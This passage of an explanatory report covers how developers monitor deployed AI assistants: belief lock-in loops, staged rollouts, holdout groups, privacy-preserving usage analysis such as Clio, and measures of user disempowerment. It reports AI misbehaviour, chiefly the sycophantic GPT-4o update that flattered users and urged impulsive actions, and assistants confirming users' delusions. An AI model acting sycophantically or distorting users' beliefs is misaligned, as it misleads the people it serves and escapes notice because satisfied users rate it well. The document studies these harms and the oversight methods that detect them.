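The theory's other assumption, which matters more for reassessing alignment, is that the same model always produces the same data, whenever the developer releases it. This rules out gradual changes such as users checking an unchanged assistant's answers less often or hospitals losing a skill. A developer can use the theory to think about repeated retraining, but needs a simulation whose state changes over time to study habits and skills.

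### Feedback between users' beliefs and a language model

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to beliefs. Language models learn people's beliefs from data and repeat them to users, who become more confident in them. Later models learn from those users. Qiu and colleagues suggest this loop could eventually lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change.

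Their formal model has one AI adviser and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every user makes a new, imprecise measurement. The adviser sees each user's overall estimate and how confident the user is in it, combines them, and reports the result. Users treat this report as independent evidence, although it already includes their earlier estimates. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the adviser then relies on their inflated confidence in the next round.

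The outcome depends on how much the adviser and the users trust each other. Let λ₁ be the weight that the adviser gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the adviser's belief. A weight of 1 equals the weight they give their own belief. The group's beliefs converge to the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1. Above 1, they lock in to a false value with certainty. With 100 users, lock-in occurs even if both weights are just above 0.1.

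The model assumes that the adviser's confidence grows with every user it hears from. Under that assumption, weights of about 0.0003 would be enough to cause lock-in among the invented assistant's 10 million users, so lock-in looks almost inevitable. If the adviser instead averaged users' beliefs, giving each a weight of 1/(N − 1), lock-in would require λ₂ > 1, meaning that users would have to trust the assistant more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, and that their model leaves out forces such as fact-checking. The model shows clearly how lock-in could happen but provides little evidence of how likely it is.

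They also ran simulations in natural language, with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, playing both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The starting opinions came from Reddit and covered four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. Some convergence is unsurprising, because the agents received no new evidence and kept consulting an authority whose only information was their own opinions. The move to an extreme is more interesting, since simple averaging would have left the group somewhere in the middle.

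Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a dataset of conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They arranged the concepts in users' messages into a tree and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop exists, they reasoned, diversity should start to fall faster when the website switches to a model version trained on newer human data. They tested for a sudden change in the trend at three of these switches, using a method called regression kink design.

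On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches, but the other measures gave ambiguous results for one switch. Over the whole period, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six analyses of these users pointed to lower diversity after a switch, but only two were statistically significant.

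The method assumes that other influences change smoothly over time, but a new version changes the model's style, abilities and safeguards all at once. Users may ask about a narrower range of topics because the new version answers differently, even if there is no feedback loop. The analysis also assumes that WildChat resembles ChatGPT use in general, although there is evidence that its users are unrepresentative. Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. They suggest testing the cause with randomized experiments in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's answers.

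### Whether language models can stand in for users

Language models make it easy to fill a simulation with people who appear to reason and change their minds, but real people may not change their minds in the same way. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Six language models then simulated each participant, using that person's demographic details and personality traits.

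Five of the six models showed no consistent bias when they also received a participant's real starting opinion. When they had to guess it, all six predicted a neutral starting opinion for too many people, and their predictions of opinions after the comments were also wrong. Adding demographic and personality details did not consistently improve the results.

A correct average could also hide large individual errors. GPT-5 Mini's average was almost exactly right, but it missed the typical participant's final opinion by 0.82 points on a five-point scale. The models changed their opinions more often than people did, though by smaller amounts. Their rankings of which comments were convincing had essentially no relation to the participants'. A developer would learn little from such a simulation about which users an assistant might mislead.

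The experiment covered a single change of opinion, whereas a long-term simulation contains many. Each round starts from the opinions the previous round produced, so even a simulation that begins with real data can move away from that data. Pohl and colleagues call this risk simulation drift.

The lock-in simulation had the advantage of starting with real opinions, but drift could have affected all the later rounds. Pohl and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rieger and Roesler in which language models followed advice far more readily than people did. Simulated users like these would give an AI authority too much weight and make lock-in look faster or more likely than it is. However, the models in the 2026 study leaned towards neutral opinions, while the agents in the lock-in simulation moved to extremes. These errors therefore have no simple correction, especially as GPT-4.1 Nano was not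 among Pohl and colleagues' six main models.

### From a simulation to a monitoring plan

Simulations are most useful for deciding what to measure. The developer would learn from the hospital simulation to record how often doctors edit drafts, how many errors reach patients and how well doctors write letters without help. The developer should begin collecting these figures before the hospital starts using the assistant, to have a baseline.

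A simulation can also justify a precaution that has only minor drawbacks. Suppose it shows that training on unread letters could multiply errors. The developer can then train only on letters that a doctor has demonstrably checked. This leaves less training data, but it is worth doing even if the simulation exaggerates the danger. Developers can also compare several such remedies much faster in a simulation than on wards, without exposing patients to a bad one.

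Predicting the size of an effect is much harder. In the retraining example, the average request after two updates is 1.8 if ε is 0.8, 1.9 if it is 0.9 and 2.2 if it is 1.2. A developer with slightly inaccurate data could confuse these cases, yet the average eventually settles at 5 in the first case and 10 in the second, and never settles in the third. Small errors in estimating how people respond can lead to very large errors in long-run predictions. For the same reason, a simulation can't reliably predict when a harm will become visible.

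A developer also should not treat a simulation that finds no harm as evidence of safety. A simulation can only contain responses that somebody thought to include, and could easily leave out something like the disputes over CT scanners in the hospitals Barley studied. The developer has to observe real people using the system and compare them with similar people who are not using it, both to find such responses and to estimate ε.

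## Releasing in stages and keeping a comparison group

Releasing a new system to some people first lets developers compare them with similar people who don't have it. In a staged rollout, the developer gives the system to a growing share of users and decides at each stage whether to continue or stop. This limits how many people a bad version can reach. The developer has to choose who gets the system first, how large each stage is and how long it lasts, and what would stop the rollout. It also has to decide whether to keep a holdout group afterwards for comparison, made up of users who stay on the old version or go without the feature.

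### Who gets the system first

| First recipients | Best for detecting | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A random share of users | Changes in individual users during the stage | Changes that reach everyone through schools and employers |
| Vetted organisations | Dangerous abilities and misuse | How ordinary users behave |
| Whole regions or institutions | Changes in rules, staffing and skills | Small effects, because there are few units to compare |

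Software companies usually release a new version to a random share of users first. Because these users are chosen at random, a large difference that later appears between them and the users still on the old version is probably due to the new version. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) describe such a system at Uber in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*. In their example, 1% of users get a feature on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% on the following days. Until the last day, an equally large control group keeps the old version. Zhao, Liu and Deb warn against testing a feature in a couple of cities and then releasing it everywhere, because users elsewhere may respond differently.

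A developer worried about misuse may stage the release in other ways. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in steps to allow time to study the risks. Between February and November 2019, OpenAI published four versions, the smallest with 124 million weights and the largest with 1.5 billion. Anyone could use each version once it was published, so the stages limited only how capable the available model was.

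In August, OpenAI said that misuse or a partner's findings could still change its plan for the largest version. One partner then showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Another found that people rated the largest version's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's (6.91 versus 6.72 out of 10). OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse and published the largest version, but admitted it couldn't know of every threat. Staging can also fail if a model leaks. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service.

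Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, to selected organisations in stages. On April 7, 2026, it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that 11 partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to find and fix software flaws. It didn't plan to release the model to the public, and intended to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous one. On June 2, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it offered access to about 150 more organisations that met its security requirements. It also wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards that a general release would need and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

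A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It now judged its safeguards strong enough for a public release, partly because outside testers had tried for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal way around them. The safeguards pass requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. The move from a handful of organisations to the public took less than three months, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If a developer publishes its conditions for release beforehand, outsiders can judge more easily whether a stage ended because of the evidence or because of the schedule.

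On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for all users and restored Fable 5 on July 1. OpenAI could not have withdrawn GPT-2 this way, because anyone could keep a copy of the published weights.

By early June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, so the restricted stage produced evidence about hacking. But it could reveal very little about how teenagers or hospital doctors would come to rely on such a model. A developer that picks its own early testers may also favour friendly ones, and testers may soften their reports to keep their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets access first.

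### How large each stage is

A small stage does less damage if something goes wrong, but a large one gives a more precise measurement. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, explain how the networking site LinkedIn balances the two. If a share q of users gets the new version and everyone else keeps the old one, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to:

1 / (q(1 − q))

The variance of the estimated effect is lowest when 50% of users get the new feature. At 1% it is about 25 times as high, which makes the margin of error about five times as wide. LinkedIn therefore uses stages of 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% to catch serious faults, and measures a feature's effect at 50%.

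For rare harms, the developer first needs to know whether a stage is likely to contain any cases at all. A 1% stage of the invented assistant's 10 million users is 100,000 people. If the assistant severely harms 1 user in 100,000, the developer should expect one case, and the chance of seeing none is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 37%

The developer could easily see no cases in the stage and then release a system that harms 100 people.

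If a stage with n users has no cases of harm, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm at about 3/n. This bound is the rate p at which a stage of that size would have only a 5% chance of containing no cases, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Solving for p gives about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In the table, the expected cases and the chance of seeing none assume a true rate of 1 in 100,000.

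| Stage | Users | Expected cases | Chance of seeing none | Upper bound if there are none | Harmed users at that rate among 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 3% | 300,000 | 3 | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 5% | 500,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.6 in 100,000 | 60 |
| 10% | 1 million | 10 | 0.005% | 0.3 in 100,000 | 30 |

These figures assume that the developer hears about every case. If it hears about only one in ten, a 1% stage will appear free of harm 90% of the time, and the upper bound rises to 30 in 100,000, or 3,000 people among all users.

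Many of the severe harms an assistant might cause also happen for other reasons. Suppose 10 in 100,000 users would have a psychiatric emergency during the stage anyway, and the assistant raises this to 11. By a standard calculation, the developer would need about 16 million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The assistant has only 10 million users, so comparing the number of cases in each group would probably not reveal the harm. The developer would have to investigate individual cases for signs that the assistant contributed.

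### How long each stage lasts

At LinkedIn, the average experiment went through four stages of about six days each. Xu and colleagues advise keeping a feature at 50% of users for at least a week, because results from a single day are biased towards heavy users. They advise staying longer if the feature's novelty is still wearing off. After the first week, more time adds little precision.

Good evidence supports using short tests for ordinary product decisions. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) cites an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix. In 95% of them, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months. Effects often shrink without changing direction. At Pinterest, one change raised daily users by 7% at first but only 2.5% later. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) reports a similar pattern in a seven-week experiment on 1.3 million users of WeChat,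 a Chinese messaging app. Effects do sometimes reverse, for instance when a game raises revenue by charging players heavily and then loses them.

These examples mostly concern how often people use a product or pay for it. They are weak evidence about slower changes in skill or judgement, and two months may be too short to see those changes.

Suppose the assistant harms some users only after three months, because they gradually stop checking its answers. A two-week stage would contain no cases, whether it had 100,000 users or 10 million, because nobody would have used the new version for long enough. The rule of three would still hold, but only for harms that appear within two weeks. Adding more short stages doesn't solve the problem. After four two-week stages, the developer would release the assistant to everyone about five weeks before the first cases appeared.

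### What stops a rollout

Developers like to check results every day. With an ordinary significance test, each check adds a chance of a false alarm, so a team that stops at the first bad result will often stop when nothing is wrong. Uber's system uses a sequential test, which sets a stricter threshold so that the team can check continuously. If the new version does significantly worse on measures such as crashes or successful logins, the system alerts the developers and can switch the feature off automatically.

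LinkedIn estimates the risk of the next stage by multiplying the relative change in a measure, the share of traffic the feature affects, and the share of users who would get it. If the risk is clearly above a limit managers have chosen, the rollout stops. If the evidence is still unclear after seven days, the rollout continues. LinkedIn accepts up to a 20% chance of continuing when the risk is too high, but only a 1% chance of stopping when the risk is acceptable. When Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments under these rules, 29% stopped before reaching half of users.

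Those settings suit a website where engineers can spot and undo a bad change quickly. They would be a poor fit for the hypothetical hospital group, where harm could take months to notice and lost skills could take years to rebuild. The system's developer should tolerate more false alarms there and treat an unclear result as a reason to wait.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A stopping rule is only useful if the developer measures the right thing. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The release was complete the next day. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

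OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these subjective impressions against the good results and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

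In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the version OpenAI chose also made people more likely to return each day. Staff told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, people who talked to the model at length noticed a problem that the A/B tests had missed.

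OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI detected the problem in only about three days because the flattery was obvious and users complained at once. If the model had become sycophantic gradually, users might not have noticed.

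Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. In March, company leaders had started receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. An A/B test comparing the April version with the March one could only have measured the additional sycophancy.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, although users can be satisfied with conversations that harm them. In its fuller account, OpenAI committed to several other changes:

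- It would treat problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

By August, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy during A/B tests, which filled the most obvious gap in the April tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users with the main GPT-5 model than with the latest GPT-4o. But OpenAI scored individual responses, so the result doesn't show whether months of conversation change a user's judgement.

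### Keeping a holdout group

Once everyone has the new version, the developer has no comparison group unless it keeps a holdout, a group of users who stay on the old version. At LinkedIn, a holdout might be 5% of users and usually lasts more than a month. For the invented assistant, 5% would be 500,000 people, and to detect an effect that takes three months to appear, the developer would have to keep them on the old version for longer than that.

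Xu and colleagues recommend a holdout only when the team has a clear question, such as whether people will use a feature differently over time. They found that most teams at LinkedIn left their holdouts running and eventually ended them without learning anything. The developer of an assistant nearly always has good reason to expect people's use of it to change, but should still decide at the start what to measure, such as how often users open the sources behind an answer.

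Much of the burden falls on the users in the holdout, who miss any improvements. Whether they must consent is a separate question. The developer also has to keep the old version running. If the developer discovers a dangerous fault, it should fix both versions, even if this makes differences between the two groups harder to detect.

Keeping a comparison group on the old version measures only the effect of the update. If both versions make people equally likely to stop checking answers, the comparison will show no difference. To measure the effect of having an assistant at all, the developer needs a group that doesn't use one, but many of the people it excludes could sign up with a competitor.

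### When the comparison group changes too

Comparisons between randomly chosen groups also assume that giving the system to one person doesn't affect anyone else. Statisticians call violations of this assumption interference. Interference makes a holdout group unreliable for measuring how institutions adapt, because the people in it attend the same changed schools and work for the same changed employers as everyone else.

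Suppose a school cuts its lessons on drafting essays because most pupils now use the assistant. Pupils in the holdout group, who don't have the assistant, lose those lessons too. Before the change, the average score on a writing test was 70. Afterwards, pupils with the assistant score 68 and pupils in the holdout group score 63. The developer would conclude that the assistant raises scores by 5 points, although both groups score lower than before. With a larger holdout group, the developer would only measure the same misleading difference more precisely.

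### Releasing to one institution at a time

Developers can partly solve this problem by releasing the system to whole institutions at different times. Suppose the invented hospital group has eight hospitals, and two start using the assistant every six months. The group draws lots to decide the order, so that it doesn't choose its best-run hospitals to go first. For the first 18 months, some hospitals are still waiting and have not reorganised their shifts or training around the assistant. The group can compare how results change in these hospitals with how they change in those that have started, much as economists did with Facebook's arrival at US colleges.

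With so few hospitals, chance is a serious problem. If the group had only four hospitals and two started early, there would be six ways to choose those two, so both early hospitals would do worse than both late ones by chance one time in six. With eight hospitals, four of them early, the equivalent chance would be only one in 70. Having thousands of patients in each hospital doesn't remove the problem, because patients in the same hospital depend on the same managers and staff.

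The delay also has drawbacks. If the assistant helps, patients at the last two hospitals wait 18 months for the benefit. The group has to support two ways of working in the meantime, and the developer must either freeze the model or accept that hospitals will start with different versions. The comparison ends when the last hospitals join, so it would not detect a loss of skill that takes three years to appear.

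Some interference remains even when whole institutions are compared. Doctors move between hospitals, and those at a waiting hospital can use the public version of the assistant on their phones. If medical schools start training students to work with AI, every hospital will eventually employ those graduates. Releasing the assistant to one region at a time could capture more of these effects, but it would leave even fewer units to compare. A local staff shortage or a change in health policy could easily explain a difference between two regions.

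## Analysing usage in aggregate

Once a staged rollout ends, most users have the same version, so the developer can no longer easily compare groups on different versions, but it still has their conversations. Usage analysis measures patterns across many real conversations, usually with automated classifiers, which today are mostly language models that label each conversation. It can cover nearly everyone who uses a system, doesn't delay anyone's access, and produces results within days. But people tell assistants about their illnesses, marriages and employers, so a developer can't simply ask its staff to read a large sample.

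### How Clio works

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn what people use its Claude models for without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A language model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Ordinary software records simpler features, such as the number of turns.
2. Clio turns each written answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then divides the conversations into clusters, sometimes thousands of them.
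3. A stronger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. The model sorts the clusters into broader categories, and those into broader ones still.
5. Analysts explore the result as a map or a tree. They can see, for example, which clusters are growing or which contain the most Japanese.

In one example from public data, a user asked for a caption for a video about small-business marketing. Clio put the request in a cluster about social media captions, which sat under social media content, which sat under digital marketing.

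Clio has four privacy safeguards. The first model has instructions to leave out private details. Clio then drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, since one very active person could otherwise fill a cluster alone. The model that writes the descriptions gets the same instructions, and another model deletes any cluster whose description still contains private information. Private information includes anything that would identify a small group, such as a business with 15 employees.

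Tamkin and colleagues tested the safeguards on 5,000 conversations. An automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the first summaries and none of the finished cluster descriptions. The auditor is a language model, although it judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. These results don't guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA (2026)* is about extracting private information from such summaries.

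Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. If users of the invented assistant held 50 million conversations a week, the developer could analyse all of them for about $24,000, or a random million for about $490. Cost is therefore no reason to limit the analysis to once a year.

### How accurate Clio is

For the main accuracy test, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language. It fell to 84% on a second set about subjects such as drug manufacturing and academic cheating, partly because the model's responses about such material were evasive and partly because some of the categories overlapped.

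People also checked each step separately. They judged 96% of 200 summaries of real conversations accurate, and found that on average about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. The summaries failed mostly on long conversations about several subjects, where the model left out some of the requests. This is a problem for studying reliance, because people who rely heavily on an assistant may well have conversations like these.

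These tests mainly show that Clio can sort conversations by topic. It is much harder to tell from a transcript whether the hospital group's doctors have stopped checking the assistant's drafts, and the 94% figure doesn't apply to that question. Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's output as a source of leads to investigate. They warn that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent, and that it will miss rare events, however serious, because it only reports patterns that many conversations share.

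### OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a model to sort messages into categories chosen in advance, whereas Clio derives its categories from the data. The sample was about 1.1 million conversations, according to Harvard, and nobody on the research team saw what users had written. To further protect privacy, the team ran approved queries in a secure system that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University.

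The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in 2024 to more than 70% in 2025. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work use occurred within groups of people who had signed up at the same time, so newcomers can't explain most of it. On Bing Copilot, by contrast, newcomers caused most of the shift in use. Growth within these groups still doesn't prove that individuals changed, since the people who stay may differ from those who leave.

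Fixed categories make this kind of comparison possible because the same label means the same thing in both years. Clusters can shift from one run to the next, but they can reveal a use that nobody thought to define. A developer can use both, looking for new patterns with clusters and then writing a fixed classifier for each one worth following. The developer still needs to check the labels against human judgement. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* points out that the team validated its classifiers on only 149 public conversations, and that people agreed only weakly with one another about some labels. Weak agreement limits how accurate a model can be on those labels.

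OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use differently, by following individual accounts. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, wrote 25 classifiers for cues such as loneliness, seeking support or the assistant's use of a pet name. Five broad classifiers ran first, and the narrower ones ran only where a related broad one had found something. The team ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations. It stored only the labels, but linked them to user identifiers.

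The most detailed results cover about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, all of whom spoke mostly English. Most triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, while a few did so in more than half. Over three months, rates stayed flat or fell for most users and rose for a small group. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model or events in those users' lives had caused the rise.

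An average can hide a large change among a small share of users. Suppose a hypothetical assistant has 10 million users, and 1% of them go from seeking emotional support in 5% of their conversations to 50%, while the rest don't change. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the overall rate rises by less than half a percentage point, even though 100,000 people now use the assistant very differently. To detect this group, the developer has to link conversations by user, which means keeping a record of which users seem lonely.

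Phang and colleagues also compared the labels with a survey. Users who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the emotional classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the labels measure something real. But only about 400 people had both completed the survey and spoken mostly English.

### A formal privacy guarantee

Clio's privacy depends on language models following instructions, and a future model may follow them less well. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on this. In plain words, the published results must be almost equally likely whether or not any one conversation was in the data, so nobody can learn much about that conversation from them. Formally, an analysis M satisfies the guarantee if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results S:

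Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With δ at zero and ε at 0.04, including a conversation can make any result at most about 4% more likely. With ε at 2, it could make a result about seven times as likely.

Analysts achieve this by adding random noise. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that resembles Clio but adds noise to the cluster centres and sizes, and skips clusters that look too small after the noise is added. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model then writes each cluster's summary from the most frequent keywords, without access to the conversations, so it has no private details to repeat.

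The noise removes a lot of information. With no privacy protection, the system's summaries covered 91% of the topics in a Clio-like baseline. At the weakest privacy setting they covered 72%, and at the strongest only 8%, as the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu, Cohen and colleagues couldn't tell which topics had disappeared, but suspect that the method systematically excludes some types of conversation. This is a serious drawback for a developer looking for an uncommon harm. A model acting as judge preferred the private summaries to the baseline's in 62–70% of comparisons, but gave both very low marks when it scored them separately.

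Very large datasets make the trade-off easier, because the noise needed to protect a count doesn't grow with the count. At an ε of 0.04, a standard method changes a single count by about 25 on average, which hardly matters for a cluster of 50,000 conversations but could halve the count for a cluster of 50. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses...* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images, keeping the total ε to 0.04 or less. The study left out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, and noise ruled out precise comparisons of how people worded their requests.

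In both studies the guarantee applies to each conversation separately rather than to all of a user's conversations together. If the data held 100 conversations from the same user, the effective ε for that user could reach 4, and a result could then be 55 times as likely with the user's data as without it. Liu, Cohen and colleagues list protecting all of a user's data as an open problem. Newer methods are appearing quickly, and *SHIP (2026)* compares five that offer a strict guarantee, including a version of Urania with hierarchical clusters.

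### Conversations that could distort a user's judgement

Topics alone don't show whether an assistant serves people well. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure something closer to that. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, they measured disempowerment potential, meaning the chance that a conversation leads to one of these outcomes. It has three forms:

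| Form | What happens in the conversation | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant could give the user false beliefs | It confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands over moral judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions that involve personal values | The assistant makes many of the user's decisions in several areas of life |

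Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. A hospital would want to know if its doctors had forgotten how to write discharge letters, but that loss might not count.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation from none to severe on the three forms. It also rated four factors that might raise the risk, including emotional attachment and the user's vulnerability. The researchers then used Clio's methods to cluster descriptions of what happened.

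Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300, and the other two severe forms were rarer. At the same rate, the hypothetical assistant's 50 million conversations a week would include 38,000 severe cases. The usual cause was the assistant enthusiastically agreeing with what the user already believed, and less often it was the assistant making things up.

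Moderate or severe potential of any form was much more common in conversations about personal matters. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for health, but below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use. The overall rate can therefore rise just because the mix of conversations changes. If ten percentage points of all use moved from software to relationships and lifestyle, the overall rate would rise by about 0.7 percentage points even if the rate within each domain stayed the same, so a developer should track each domain separately.

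The classifiers' ratings fell within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, and the first screening kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered. These results are reasonable for finding patterns but give weaker support to the 0.076% figure, because a moderate case rated as severe still counts as agreement. The figure also represents only about 1,140 conversations, so if the classifier wrongly rated 1 in 3,000 conversations as severe, nearly half of the 1,140 would be errors. The classifier for users who treat Claude as an authority also made obvious mistakes, such as including users who made Claude call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues say the rates aren't precise estimates.

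### Why satisfied users are weak evidence

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. In this data, the rate of disempowerment potential rose over time, for reasons that remain unclear. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three forms of disempowerment and in every domain.

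The researchers also looked at cases where the harm seemed to have happened. Users who regretted sending a message that Claude had written gave low ratings, but users who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave higher ratings than average. Someone whose false suspicion has just been confirmed feels understood. Ratings therefore fall only when people notice the harm, so a developer that relies on them will miss harm that users never notice. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had also done well with users before its release.

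People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Some may want to hand over a decision and be right to do so. Ratings can't distinguish these users from the ones who were misled, and that alone is reason not to use ratings as the main warning sign.

Training on such ratings could make the problem worse, but the evidence is mixed. The researchers tested a standard preference model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, on 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. A developer that wants fewer disempowering answers will probably have to train for that directly.

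### What conversations leave out

The December study analysed each conversation separately, partly for privacy reasons. It defines severe action distortion as involving many decisions across several areas of life. But a person could hand over one decision a day to an AI system in separate short chats, each of which would look mild. Individual adaptation might well happen this way, and a method that never links a user's conversations can't detect it.

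Much of the harm would also happen outside the chat. A user who loses a friend after sending a message the assistant wrote may never tell the assistant. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and consider this a likely minimum, partly because people may not notice when their beliefs become distorted. Growing reliance can make the logs look better, because a doctor who no longer checks drafts challenges them less often. The hospital group might not appear in the data. Anthropic's published Clio results leave out business customers, so similar results for the invented assistant would not show how institutions adapt.

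Even a change that does show up in the data may come from the measuring tool. Developers replace their classifiers as better models appear, and a small difference in errors matters a great deal when the harm is rare. In this invented example, 1,000 of every million conversations are harmful both before and after the switch:

| Per million conversations | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
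| Harmful conversations flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 200 | 500 |
| Reported rate | 0.10% | 0.13% |

The reported rate rises by 30% although users have not changed. A larger sample wouldn't help. With 1.5 million conversations a week, a false rise of this size would easily be statistically significant. The developer can measure the effect by running both classifiers on the same conversations when it switches, and by keeping a fixed set of human-labelled examples to test every new version. It has to do this promptly, because it may soon have to delete the old conversations.

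## Weighing conversation privacy against detecting harm

Deleting old conversations protects the people who wrote them, but it destroys the linked histories that a developer needs to detect slow changes in individuals. If the developer keeps those histories for months, a hacker, a court or a curious employee could read them.

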